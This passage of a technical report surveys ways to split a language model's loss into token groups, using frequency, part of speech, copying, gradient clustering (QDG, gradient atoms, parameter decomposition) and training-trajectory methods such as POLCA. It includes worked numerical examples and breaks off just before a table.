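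A larger vocabulary lowered the loss on frequent words and raised it on rare ones. In a run on about 30 billion tokens, the overall loss fell from 2.991 to 2.941 nats, and the frequent words' share of it fell from 77.6% to 74.2%. Multiplying the shares by the totals shows that the contribution from frequent words fell by 0.139 nats and the contribution from all other words rose by 0.089, a net drop of 0.050. Frequent words therefore account for 278% of the improvement. Such percentages are hard to interpret when some groups get worse, but the contributions in nats are still correct.

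Kim also compared Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Paloma validation set. Their overall losses were 4.32, 2.51 and 2.26 nats, respectively. Frequent words accounted for roughly 48% of the loss in the smallest model and almost 70% in the other two. Kim concludes that making a model larger brings the same frequent-word benefit as enlarging its vocabulary. The identity supports this for the step from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, where frequent words supplied between 60% and 80% of the improvement, allowing for rounding in the figures. It does not do so for the step from 160 million to 1 billion, where most of the 1.81-nat improvement came from less common words. The contribution of frequent words fell from about 2.07 to 1.76 nats, and that drop accounted for less than a fifth of the improvement.

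The smallest model's figure also looks odd. Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, which would predict a fall of about 14% between these two sizes, but Kim reports 42%. The test texts differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, so the drop between these sizes is weak evidence about scaling in either direction.

Kim's average loss on frequent words probably can't be used in the identity, because it seems to give each of the 2,500 words equal weight. The identity needs an average over occurrences, in which "the" counts every time it appears. For the largest Pythia model, Kim reports an average of 3.38 nats on frequent words, while the model's overall loss is 2.26. If frequent words make up about three quarters of the text, an average of 3.38 over occurrences would mean they contribute about 2.5 nats, more than the entire loss.

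In an earlier study, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) measured how well frequency predicts the loss on individual tokens. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times from different random starting points and followed its loss on 1 million unseen tokens. A token's overall frequency explained 27% of the variation in final loss. Adding the token's probability given the four tokens before it, which they calculated from counts in the training data, explained another 33%. Four further features, including context length and part of speech, together added only 2%.

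A table of short phrases predicts about three fifths of the differences in loss between tokens, at least for a model this small. The other two fifths reflect both what the model gained from longer contexts and subtler skills and the unpredictability of the text. The five runs had high loss on nearly the same tokens, with an average correlation of 0.98 between their final losses. The loss on a token therefore depends mainly on the text and the training recipe, and repeating the training would change the group totals very little.

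### Part of speech

Content words are harder to predict than function words. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports results for three sizes of GPT-2, an older family of OpenAI models, on 600 passages. Of the content-word tokens, 42.4% were outside the model's ten most probable tokens, compared with 12.0% of function-word tokens. The gap was similar in all nine combinations of model size and type of text. With a cutoff of 50 tokens, the figures were 24.4% and 2.7%. These figures can't go into the identity because they are based on ranks, and a token's rank doesn't determine its loss. A token ranked 11th may have had a loss of 4 bits or 9.

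*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) limited how much preceding text GPT-J, an open model, could use for each prediction, and measured how the mean loss on each part of speech changed. For most parts of speech, the loss levelled off once the model had between 16 and 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest category when the context was short, but their loss kept falling as it got longer, and beyond 162 tokens they were easier to predict than common nouns.

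Names probably become easier to predict with more context because a name that has already appeared in a document tends to come back. The ranking of the groups therefore depends on how much context the researcher allows. On passages of 50 tokens, names would look like the model's greatest weakness, and on passages of 1,000 tokens they would look easier than ordinary nouns.

Part of speech added less than 1% to the variation that Chang and colleagues could explain after they had entered frequency and phrase probability into the calculation. Function words are frequent and often complete a common phrase, so those two features already accounted for most of what the label "function word" could explain. The result is therefore consistent with the large gap between content and function words.

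### Position in the context

Tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than tokens near its beginning, because the model has more preceding text to use. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared the mean loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage in models that Anthropic had trained. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. During a short window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap grew to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

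The 0.4-nat gap was also nearly the same in models of very different sizes, except single-layer models, which never developed it. Larger models must therefore have improved about as much on the 50th token as on the 500th. This grouping gives little evidence that the benefits of scale come from better use of long passages. In the GPT-J comparison, too, the larger models gained mostly from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens of context. Both results come from 2022, when models could read much shorter passages than they can now.

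A token's position limits how much context the model can use, but it doesn't show how much the model needs. The 500th token may be the "States" in "United States", which is easy to predict from the previous word alone. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups tokens by the shortest context with which the model recovers 90% of the predictive performance it has with the full context. Tokens that needed longer contexts were on average learned later in training, and the trend continued past 256 tokens of context. This method takes more computing than grouping by position, because the model has to predict each token many times with different amounts of context.

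### Text copied from earlier in the passage

The sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw early in training coincided with the appearance of induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the passage contained A and then B, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears. The head does this for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occur in the training data.

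The researchers compared losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window, and most of the changes were on repeated text. The last token of "Dursleys" became much easier to predict, since the name had appeared several times. The first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder, because "Mrs" had twice come before "Dursley" and the model now predicted "Dursley" again. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all of the advantage of late tokens over early ones. Olsson and colleagues say their evidence for large models is only correlational. Even so, copied tokens are one of the few groups for which researchers have identified a mechanism in the model as well as a pattern in the text.

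Michaud and colleagues used a simple rule to find such tokens, counting a token as copied if it and the two tokens before it appeared earlier in the same passage in the same order. They call the rule "not very comprehensive". It misses copying in which the earlier wording was slightly different. It also counts the third word of "one of the" as copied when the phrase has already occurred, though any competent model would predict that word without looking back.

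A less obvious problem is that the rule uses the token that actually came next, so the copied group contains only the places where copying gave the right answer, and "Mrs Potter" falls into some other group. This exaggerates the benefit of learning to copy. Suppose a passage has 100 places where the previous two tokens have occurred before, and the text repeats itself in 60 of them. A model that has not learned to copy gives the repetition a probability of 0.3, and one that has learned gives it 0.6. The second model's loss is 1 bit lower on each of the 60 repeated tokens, or 60 bits in total. In the other 40 places, it has less probability left for the token that actually came next. If it reduces all the alternatives in proportion, its loss is 0.81 bits higher each time, or 32 bits in total. The net reduction is 28 bits, less than half of what the copied group shows.

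Defining the group by the context alone, here as all 100 places where the previous two tokens have occurred before, fixes this problem. The same problem arises with any group defined by what came next, including sentences in which characters act on their beliefs.

### Kind of document

Grouping tokens by the document they come from needs no linguistic labels, because most training collections record the source of each text. Loss can differ a good deal between types of text, as with the poems and web pages in the first section, and part of the difference may come from a difference in their floors.

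Wang and colleagues compared how predictions of tokens from different types of document improve during training. They trained more than 110 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss over training to estimate when the loss fell and by how much. The median fall in each of the seven document categories they compared was within 5% of the overall median, with code slightly above it and English reference material slightly below.

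The timing differed much more. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages improved earliest, followed by mathematics and reference material, and then by explicit reasoning, question-and-answer text and code. A category's share of the improvement therefore depends on which two checkpoints are compared. General prose would account for much of the gain between two early checkpoints, and code and reasoning would account for a larger share between two late ones, even though a typical token in each category gains about the same amount in the end. A statement such as "code accounts for 20% of the improvement" should specify the two checkpoints.

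### Sorting by difficulty

Researchers also group tokens by the loss itself, usually to find out whether one model beats another on all tokens or only some. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models whose random starting parameters differed in size. It ranks the tokens by the average of the two models' losses and divides them into ten equal bins. The model with smaller starting values did better overall because of large gains on a minority of tokens, which were neither very easy nor nearly impossible to predict. The paper measures these gains as differences in probability, so they don't add up to the difference in loss.

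Averaging the two losses before sorting is a sensible precaution. If the bins had been based on one model's loss alone, the hardest bin would have contained the tokens on which that model happened to do badly, and the other model would have looked better there even if the two were equally good.

*Rho-1* (2024) sorts tokens by how their loss changes during training. It measures the loss on each token after every billion tokens of training, fits a straight line to these losses, and compares the line's two ends. A token whose loss falls by more than 0.2 counts as going from high to low, and one whose loss rises by more than 0.2 counts as going from low to high. The rest are flat, and count as staying low if their final loss is no higher than the model's average and as staying high otherwise. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and a token whose loss falls steeply and then rises again can end up among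 the flat ones.

A researcher can't tell from a high, flat loss whether a token is unpredictable or merely too hard for the model being studied. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) has examples of both. Tokens whose loss stopped changing early in the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model had also stopped changing in larger models, as one would expect if there were nothing more to learn about them. The small model's loss on other tokens rose steadily after the first tenth of training. In larger models, the loss on those same tokens rose at first and then fell, so the small model had failed because of its own limits and not because the text was unpredictable.

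A group's large share of the loss therefore doesn't show how much a better model could reduce it. If writers picked each word in a group from 100 equally good options, the group's loss would be all floor, like the loss on the coin toss in the first section, yet its mean of 6.6 bits would fall in the middle of the range that dominates the Pythia losses. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that their models had slightly higher losses after common descriptions of ordinary situations, and they suspect this is because such descriptions allow more continuations.

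### Why a group is not a skill

The analyst chooses the groups, and the same token can fit several. The last piece of "Dursleys" is part of a name, a repeated string, a rare word and a token from a novel. A researcher who groups by part of speech credits the improvement in its loss to names, while one who groups by repetition credits all of it to copying. Both totals are exact, but adding them would count the same bits twice. Crossing the two schemes, with separate groups for repeated names, new names, repeated ordinary words and so on, keeps the sum exact and shows how far the schemes overlap. It also leaves fewer tokens in each group, and the analyst still has to decide which schemes to cross.

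A single skill can also lower the loss on tokens in several groups. Knowing what a character wants might help a model predict a verb in one sentence, a name in the next and the word "not" in a third. No grammatical category contains all three tokens, so the reduction in loss is spread over several rows of the table, each of which also includes reductions from vocabulary, grammar and topic. Conversely, two models can have the same loss on a token for different reasons. Chang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since a model may reach the same loss on a word by using its frequency at one point in training and more careful reasoning at another.

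The story about Anna's keys shows how a token's label can mislead. The rule that Michaud and colleagues used counts the final "drawer" as copied because it follows "in the" and the phrase "in the drawer" appears in the first sentence. A model with a good induction head might give it a high probability without representing Anna or her beliefs. If the story had Ben putting the keys "in the cupboard", "in the" would have two earlier continuations. Simple copying would then no longer determine which one comes next, but the rule would still count "drawer" as copied.

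## Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to group tokens by what the model does to predict them, rather than by features of the text that a person can describe in advance, as grammatical labels and copying rules do. Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), computes the gradient of the loss on each token and clusters tokens whose gradients point in similar directions. It relies on the idea that a skill occupies particular parameters. If a model uses one skill on two tokens, changing those parameters should alter the loss on both, while changing other parameters should have little effect on either. Michaud and colleagues concede that this is a crude way to tell whether two predictions rely on the same mechanism. QDG needs only the finished model, whereas the method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clusters tokens by their history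 during training.

### The procedure

The steps below include the choices that Michaud and colleagues made in their main experiment.

1. Run a model on held-out text and record its loss on every token. They used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers, and the test portion of the Pile.
2. Keep only the tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that the model gave the correct token a probability above about 90%. If a model predicts a token badly, it may have no mechanism for that token, so there is nothing to find. Michaud and colleagues also suspected that very easy tokens are more likely to be monogenic, that is, to depend on a single quantum.
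3. Drop copied tokens, using the rule from the previous section (the token and the two before it appeared earlier in the passage). Such tokens are common enough to crowd out other skills, and QDG had trouble clustering them together in early experiments.
4. Take 10,000 of the remaining tokens and compute the gradient of the loss on each one separately. Keep only the entries for the attention and feed-forward layers. The embedding and unembedding parameters, which translate tokens into internal vectors and back, are very numerous and may reveal more about the input and output than about the computation between them. The layer-norm parameters, which rescale the vectors inside the network, seemed less informative in tests on toy problems.
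5. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
6. For every pair of tokens, calculate the cosine of the angle between their gradients and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(cosine)/π. This is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
7. Group the tokens by spectral clustering, with the number of clusters set to 400.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as a network in which tokens with more similar gradients have stronger links. It uses these links to calculate coordinates for each token that place strongly linked tokens close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then divides the tokens into clusters by their positions. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, which the theory doesn't determine.

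Putting each token into exactly one cluster means assuming that all the tokens are monogenic, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 tokens there are about 50 million pairs, and each comparison involves two lists of 19 million numbers. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one high-end graphics processor, and Michaud and colleagues did not apply the method to the larger Pythia models.

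### Three small gradients

Suppose a model had only three parameters, and a researcher wanted to compare its gradients on three tokens. The first two tokens continue a sequence, and the third is a line break in text wrapped at a fixed width. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Gradient | Length | Normalized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" after "1, 2, 3," | (0.30, 0.40, 0) | 0.50 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
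| "D" after "A, B, C," | (0.04, 0.03, 0) | 0.05 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Line break | (0.12, 0, 0.16) | 0.20 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The cosine of two normalized gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For "4" and "D" the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the angle is about 16 degrees and the angular similarity is 1 − 16/180, or 0.91. For "4" and the line break the cosine is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the angle is about 69 degrees and the similarity is 0.62. For "D" and the line break the similarity is 0.66. Clustering these tokens into two groups would put "4" and "D" together and leave the line break on its own.

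Without normalization, "4" would have seemed to match the line break more closely than "D". The raw gradients for "4" and the line break give a sum of products of 0.036, while those for "4" and "D" give 0.024. The gradient for "D" is short because the model is already nearly certain of that token.

The line break shares one parameter with the other two tokens, so its similarity to them is above 0.5, the value for unrelated gradients. The model might use that parameter for several skills, or predicting the line break might partly depend on counting. The researcher can't determine which explanation is right from the similarity score alone.

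### What the clusters contained

With 400 clusters, the average cluster has 25 tokens. One contains many different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence. Another contains line breaks in text with a limited line length. Most clusters, however, consist of predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues read through the clusters and found that the predictions in each usually shared a reason as well as an answer. They describe many, but not all, of the clusters as coherent, and they did not use a formal score.

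The way gradients are computed probably explains why the tokens in so many clusters share one answer. The gradient for a token starts from the difference between the model's probabilities and the token that came next, and is computed backward through the layers. Two tokens with the same answer start from similar differences, so their gradients will be similar in the last layers even if the model reached the answer in different ways. Leaving out the unembedding parameters reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

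Michaud and colleagues also applied QDG to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. This time they used a looser threshold, accepting any token with a loss below 1 bit, which means the model gave it a probability above 50%. They again used 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", which is how many of the stories begin. Another contained the comma after phrases such as "All of a sudden", and a third contained the quotation mark that opens a character's speech.

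The cluster that comes closest to story tracking contains nouns that refer to something mentioned earlier. In one example, a girl asks to touch a sunflower and later rides her bike past it. In another, a man finds a boy's wagon and the boy gets it back. Predicting these nouns requires information about which objects are in the story, but not about what any character thinks of them. In several examples, copying the earlier noun might be enough.

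### Do the cluster sizes follow the predicted law?

If each cluster corresponded to one quantum, the cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the use frequencies. Given the exponent of 0.083 for Pythia's loss, cluster size should fall with rank with an exponent of 1.083, a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot. To test this, Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters, plotted size against rank for each run, and measured the slope of the envelope, the line along the outer edge of all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24.

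They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory. But an error of 0.2 allows any slope between −1.04 and −1.44, including the −1.34 that would follow from Chinchilla's exponent, so we can't tell from the cluster sizes which exponent is closer to the truth.

The uncertainty estimate draws on two tests in which the right answer was known. In the first, Michaud and colleagues trained a network on the artificial parity problem, made up of 500 subtasks, that they had built to test the theory. They then ran QDG on 10,000 inputs on which the network's loss was close to zero. Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the slope of the cluster sizes was about −1.1, while the true slope was −1.4.

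That is an error of 0.3 on a problem much better suited to QDG than ordinary text, since every parity input depends on exactly one subtask. If QDG also flattened the slope by 0.3 on text, the true slope there would be around −1.5, which is further than the measured slope from the −1.08 the theory predicts.

The second test used simulated gradients. Each of 1,000 subtasks had a random center, and the gradients of its tokens were scattered around that center. The simulation best matched the irregular shape of the Pythia curves when the gradients had 1,000 dimensions and the standard deviation of the scatter was twice that of the centers. With that much scatter, the cosine between two gradients from the same subtask averages only about 0.2, which gives an angular similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for unrelated gradients. Michaud and colleagues then varied the true exponent from 0.8 to 1.5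 and found that estimates from the envelope had an error of roughly 0.2.

Both tests concern the distribution of cluster sizes. A method could get this distribution approximately right and still put the wrong tokens together.

### Easy tokens hold little of the loss

Even a perfect set of clusters would not show how much of the loss each skill accounts for, because QDG uses only tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. A token kept by the 0.1-nat rule has a loss of at most 0.144 bits. If such tokens made up 30% of a text and had an average loss of 0.05 bits, and the model's average loss over the whole text was 4.0 bits per token, they would contribute 0.015 bits per token, or less than 0.4% of the total. A cluster with 2% of the kept tokens would account for less than 0.01% of the model's loss.

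Cluster size is also a poor guide to the achieved share, the part of the model's past reduction in loss that came from a skill. For example, two clusters might each have 50 tokens, but the answer in the first is always a word that makes up 5% of all text, and the answer in the second is always a word that makes up 0.01%. Compared with a unigram predictor, a model that is now almost certain of both has saved about 4.3 bits per token in the first cluster and 13.3 in the second, so the second cluster represents about three times as many bits. Some of these bits may also belong to other skills that the model needs for the same tokens.

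The selection is especially unhelpful for tokens that depend on a mind. In the story of Anna's keys, even a model that gave "drawer" a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.105 nats, just above the limit, so QDG would leave the token out. A more confident model could get below the limit, but the copying rule would still remove the token.

Clustering can also miss rare skills. If a skill helps on one token in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 tokens will contain about one example, and one token can't form a cluster. Collecting 25 examples, the average cluster size in the Pythia run, would take about 250,000 tokens and 625 times as many comparisons.

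### One cluster, two mechanisms

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which Michaud co-authored, increased the sample to 100,000 tokens. It used the same small Pythia model, here called Pythia-70M because the parameter count includes the embedding layers. Comparing every pair of gradients would have taken too long, so the researchers compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers. Each number is the sum of a small random selection of the gradient's entries, some with their signs reversed, which approximately preserves the angles between gradients. They then applied k-means directly to the compressed gradients.

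In other runs, they clustered 8,192 tokens by activations, the numbers a model passes between its layers as it processes text. They also clustered by each activation's estimated effect on the prediction. As in QDG, they kept only confident, correct predictions, with a loss limit of 0.1 or 0.3 nats. Their rule for excluding copied tokens was broader than QDG's, and removed any token that had already followed the same previous token anywhere in the passage.

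Marks and colleagues then studied how the model makes the predictions in a cluster. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Human raters found these features easier to interpret than individual neurons. For each cluster, Marks and colleagues estimated which features would change the loss most if set to zero, and mapped the connections between them. They did this automatically for thousands of clusters.

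Two clusters examined in detail each turned out to combine separate mechanisms. One contains predictions of the word "to" before a verb. The model predicts some of these from a preceding word that often takes an infinitive, as in "They were excited to", and others from the object of a verb that often takes one, as in "They asked us to". The other cluster contains predictions of the next item in a series. Some of the features involved increase any number or letter by one, while others recognize only a particular repeated pattern, such as a word that was followed by 3 earlier in the text.

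So a cluster that looks like one skill to a reader may contain two, and its size would be the sum of their use frequencies. Marks and colleagues chose these examples to show what the circuits can reveal, so the examples don't indicate how often clusters combine skills. They describe evaluating their clusters and circuits as an open problem.

Features might offer another way to measure a skill's effect on the loss, since a researcher can remove one and measure the loss again. But when Marks and colleagues replaced the activations passed from one layer to the next with a dictionary's reconstruction, the loss rose by between 0.24 and 0.58 nats, depending on the layer, which is much more than the effect of any rare skill on the mean loss. They reduce the problem by adding back the part that the dictionary misses as an error term, but that term has no interpretation, so its contribution to a prediction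 remains unexplained.

### Measuring the response of each attention head

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Timaeus, describes each token with one number per attention head, which is shorter than a gradient. The method samples many slightly altered copies of a trained model and measures how a quantity tied to each head varies together with the loss on that token. The resulting number, called a susceptibility, estimates how much the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

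They calculated these lists for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They used Pythia-14M, which is even smaller than the model in the QDG experiment. Their clustering algorithm, which looks for groups of tokens with many links to one another and few to other tokens, found 510 clusters. They checked 30 clusters at random and judged that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

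The clusters often depend more on a token's role than on its identity. The asterisk falls in one set of clusters when it means multiplication and in another when it marks italics. Another cluster contains several different letters that serve as variables after a multiplication sign. Gordon and colleagues found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) in the sparse autoencoders of a larger Pythia model, so about half of the patterns appear with two quite different methods. They warn against reading too much into this percentage, partly because a token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster.

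Counting skills this way is harder than the number 510 suggests. The tokens in these clusters were still close together when Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the clusters are not unique to the smallest model. But when they searched for clusters in the larger models from scratch, they found fewer, between 241 and 358, although the quanta hypothesis implies that larger models should have more skills. They suggest that the measurements get noisier as models grow, and that responses to more patterns blur the boundaries between clusters.

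Their clusters can't be used to divide up the loss either. The algorithm rejects groups with too many outside links, so it leaves tokens in the dense middle of the data unclustered. The sample also contains equal numbers of tokens from each part of the Pile, regardless of each part's real share, so a cluster's size doesn't match how often its pattern occurs in the training text.

### Gradients as sums of several skills

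Clustering assigns each token to one skill. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) instead expressed each gradient as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, so one gradient can involve several skills. Rosser used gradients from whole documents, not single tokens. The model was Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 instruction-response examples. Fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million added parameters, and Rosser computed gradients only for these.

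Some directions in parameter space affect the loss much more than others and would dominate any comparison of gradients. Rosser therefore rescaled the directions so that a step of a given size changed the loss by about the same amount in each, then learned 500 dictionary entries, called atoms. To check an atom, Rosser took the 20 documents that used it most and averaged the cosine similarity between their original gradients.

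Only 43 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.1, and only five above 0.5. Those five were short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, arithmetic, and sorting into several categories. The atoms represent kinds of task more than topics. Rosser describes most of the other 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. Some tasks had several atoms. Among the top 50, five were for code generation and three for grammar correction. Counting atoms would therefore overcount some skills, and it would miss any that the 5,000 documents rarely required.

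Rosser also tested whether the atoms affect behavior, which the QDG experiments did not test for their clusters. Adding one atom to the model's parameters, or subtracting it, changed the share of responses with a bulleted list from 33% to 94% or to 0%. This atom scored only 0.103 for agreement among its gradients. The yes-or-no atom scored 0.647, but raised the share of yes-or-no answers by at most 12 percentage points. Agreement among a group's gradients is therefore a weak guide to how much the group affects a model's behavior.

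### Splitting the parameters themselves

Another line of work applies the same idea to the model's parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that writes the parameters as a sum of components and trains the components so that each input needs only a few of them. It assumes that a network's parameters are the sum of its mechanisms. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method use less compute and depend less on its settings, but still tested it on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that is closer to QDG, because it looks for a set of parameter directions that can reconstruct the gradients of individual inputs.

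*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) applied one of these methods to a full language model for the first time, decomposing a four-layer model with 67 million parameters trained on the Pile. The method aims to preserve the model's output on any input, no matter which of the components that input doesn't need are removed. Earlier versions tested random combinations of removals. The new one searches for the combinations that change the output most, so a component can't seem unnecessary only because other components made up for its absence.

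Bushnaq and colleagues report that most of the resulting pieces are easy to interpret and that the method splits a concept into near-copies less often than the dictionaries they compared it with. They traced how the pieces interact when the model closes a bracket or chooses a possessive pronoun of the right gender. They also edited the parameters by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

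This approach is better than QDG for dividing up the loss. A component either matters for a given token or doesn't, several components can matter for the same token, and a researcher can remove one and measure the loss again on tokens of any difficulty. The fraction of tokens for which a component matters would directly estimate its use frequency. But the increases in loss from removing components one at a time may not add up to the increase from removing them all, because one prediction may depend on two of them together.

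### Beliefs, intentions and points of view

None of the clusters, atoms or components that these researchers describe in detail represents a belief, an intention or a point of view. Apart from the nouns in the children's stories, two come close. Gordon and colleagues found a cluster with "will", "must", "should" and "would". People use these words to state intentions and duties, but the cluster's tokens share a grammatical position, after a noun or pronoun that is the subject of a sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues edited the prediction of emotions, which are states of mind. But a model can often predict an emotion word from nearby words, such as "tears" or "smiled", without representing what the character believes or wants.

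This is weak evidence that language models lack such skills. Michaud and colleagues never published their full list of clusters, as Gordon and colleagues point out, and the published examples are mostly patterns that are easy to recognize. The models are also too small for a fair test. Clustering can't find a skill that the model doesn't have, and Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training in the study of stories like Anna's from the first section.

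Even if a model could track what characters know, the clusters might not show it. The tokens that benefit from this skill vary in both their answers and their grammar. Since tokens with the same answer tend to have similar gradients, QDG might scatter them over many clusters, each with other uses of the same word. QDG can sometimes group tokens by skill despite their different answers, as it did with continued number sequences, but continuing a sequence is a much more uniform task than following a story.

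Rosser's model is by far the largest these researchers decomposed, and it may be large enough to represent some beliefs. But its gradients came from instructions and responses, and Rosser thinks more natural text might yield different atoms.

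## Following groups of tokens through training

QDG compares how a finished model's parameters affect different tokens. A researcher who has saved checkpoints can instead compare when the model learned to predict them. If the loss on two tokens stays flat for thousands of steps and then falls at the same time, the model may have learned one skill that helps predict both. This comparison can include difficult tokens, because a fall in loss from 9 bits to 6 is as visible as a fall from 3 to 0.

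### Clustering whole loss curves

The simplest method is to record the loss on every held-out token at many checkpoints, then cluster the tokens by their losses at these checkpoints. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tried this on LEGO, a synthetic task in which the skill behind each example is known. The researchers trained a model ten times, each on a different random mixture of the skills, and evaluated it at 120 checkpoints per run. The clusters matched the true skills with 61.0% accuracy, compared with 38.4% when the researchers clustered the trained model's internal vectors.

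Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a token of real text typically sits on a high plateau, drops over a short stretch of training and settles on a lower plateau. At any moment, most of the fall in the mean loss comes from tokens in the middle of their drop. The S-shaped curve they fitted to each token captures its dominant drop, so a token with two drops still gets a single learning time.

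Clustering tokens by their whole loss curves works poorly for polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills. Suppose a model learns skill A at step 1,000 and skill B at step 5,000. Loss falls early on tokens that depend only on A, late on tokens that depend only on B, and twice on tokens that depend on both. Clustering produces three groups, none of which contains all the tokens that depend on A. Ten skills could produce 1,023 combinations, each with its own curve. Clustering also merges unrelated skills that the model happens to learn at the same time.

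### Loss Change Allocation

One way to deal with polygenic tokens is to split up each token's fall in loss before clustering. Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra do this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). They adapted it from Loss Change Allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues developed at Uber (*LCA*, 2019) to find which of a network's parameters were responsible for its learning.

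During one training step, every parameter moves a little. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, so the change in loss is approximately

change in loss ≈ sum over parameters of (slope × distance moved).

A parameter that moves by 0.01 where the slope is −3 nats per unit gets credit for lowering the loss by 0.03 nats. A parameter that doesn't move, or moves where the slope is zero, gets none. The credits add up to the total change in loss, apart from an error caused by slopes changing during each step. To reduce this error, Lan and colleagues also measured the slopes halfway through each step, and at more points where necessary, until the error over a whole run was below 1%. They calculated every gradient over the entire training set, which is slow, and tested the method only on small image classifiers.

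Averaged over a run, 50% to 58% of the parameters that had any effect at a given step lowered the loss, depending on the network, and the rest raised it. In one network, the whole first layer and the whole last layer raised the loss over the course of training. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values let the network reach a lower loss. Freezing the first layer also removed its harmful contribution, but the other layers then lowered the loss by less, and the network did no better overall. So the measured contribution of a part of the model to the loss may not match what would happen without that part.

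The credits also depend on the order of changes during training. Suppose the loss is 1 − xy, and training moves both x and y from 0 to 1. If x moves first, the loss stays at 1 until y moves, so y gets all the credit, and if y moves first, x gets it all. The total credit is 1 in both cases. Skills that depend on one another, like those needed to predict where Anna looks for her keys, behave like x and y. Loss Change Allocation would therefore give a definite split of the saved bits for one training run, but the split could differ in another.

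### How POLCA works

POLCA makes three changes. It measures the loss on each token separately, uses directions that combine many parameters, and adds a correction for curvature. The directions come from eigenvectors of the Hessian, a square table of how fast the slope of the loss for each parameter changes as each parameter moves. A small step along an eigenvector changes the slope only in that direction, and the eigenvalue is the curvature there, so a large eigenvalue means the loss surface bends sharply. For a model with 9.5 million parameters, the full table would have about 90 trillion entries, so Kangaslahti and colleagues used a method that finds the top eigenvectors without writing it out.

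They chose these directions for two reasons. Earlier research had found that most of the movement in training takes place in a small number of high-curvature directions. They also expected each such direction to mark a boundary between kinds of example that the model treats differently. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model and save checkpoints often.
2. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the mean loss curves most sharply, considering only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and add it to the list.
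3. For each token, each direction and each pair of neighboring checkpoints, estimate how much the movement along that direction changed the token's loss.
4. Add up these changes from the start of training. The running total is the token's projected loss along that direction.
5. Discard any direction along which the mean projected loss rises over training, since the model was probably only oscillating there. For each remaining direction, discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
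6. Cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of similar curves and leaves the outliers unassigned.

The estimate in step 3 is

change along b ≈ s·m + ½·c·m²,

where m is how far the model moved along direction b, s is the slope of the token's loss along b at the earlier checkpoint, and c is the curvature of the token's loss along b. The first term is the same calculation as in Loss Change Allocation, with a direction in place of a parameter. The second term corrects for the change in slope during the move. For example, with a slope of −3 bits per unit, a move of 0.5 and a curvature of 4, the first term is −1.5 bits and the second is +0.5, so the loss falls by 1 bit.

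Measuring c for every token would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the curvature of the mean loss by the ratio of the change in the token's slope along b to the change in the mean slope. This estimate would be accurate if b were also an eigenvector of the token's own Hessian, which they concede is unlikely. The correction made little difference in their experiments, so researchers with limited computing power could probably leave it out.

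### A smooth curve made of two steps

The table below follows one token that depends on two skills. The changes along direction A and direction B add up to the change in the token's loss.

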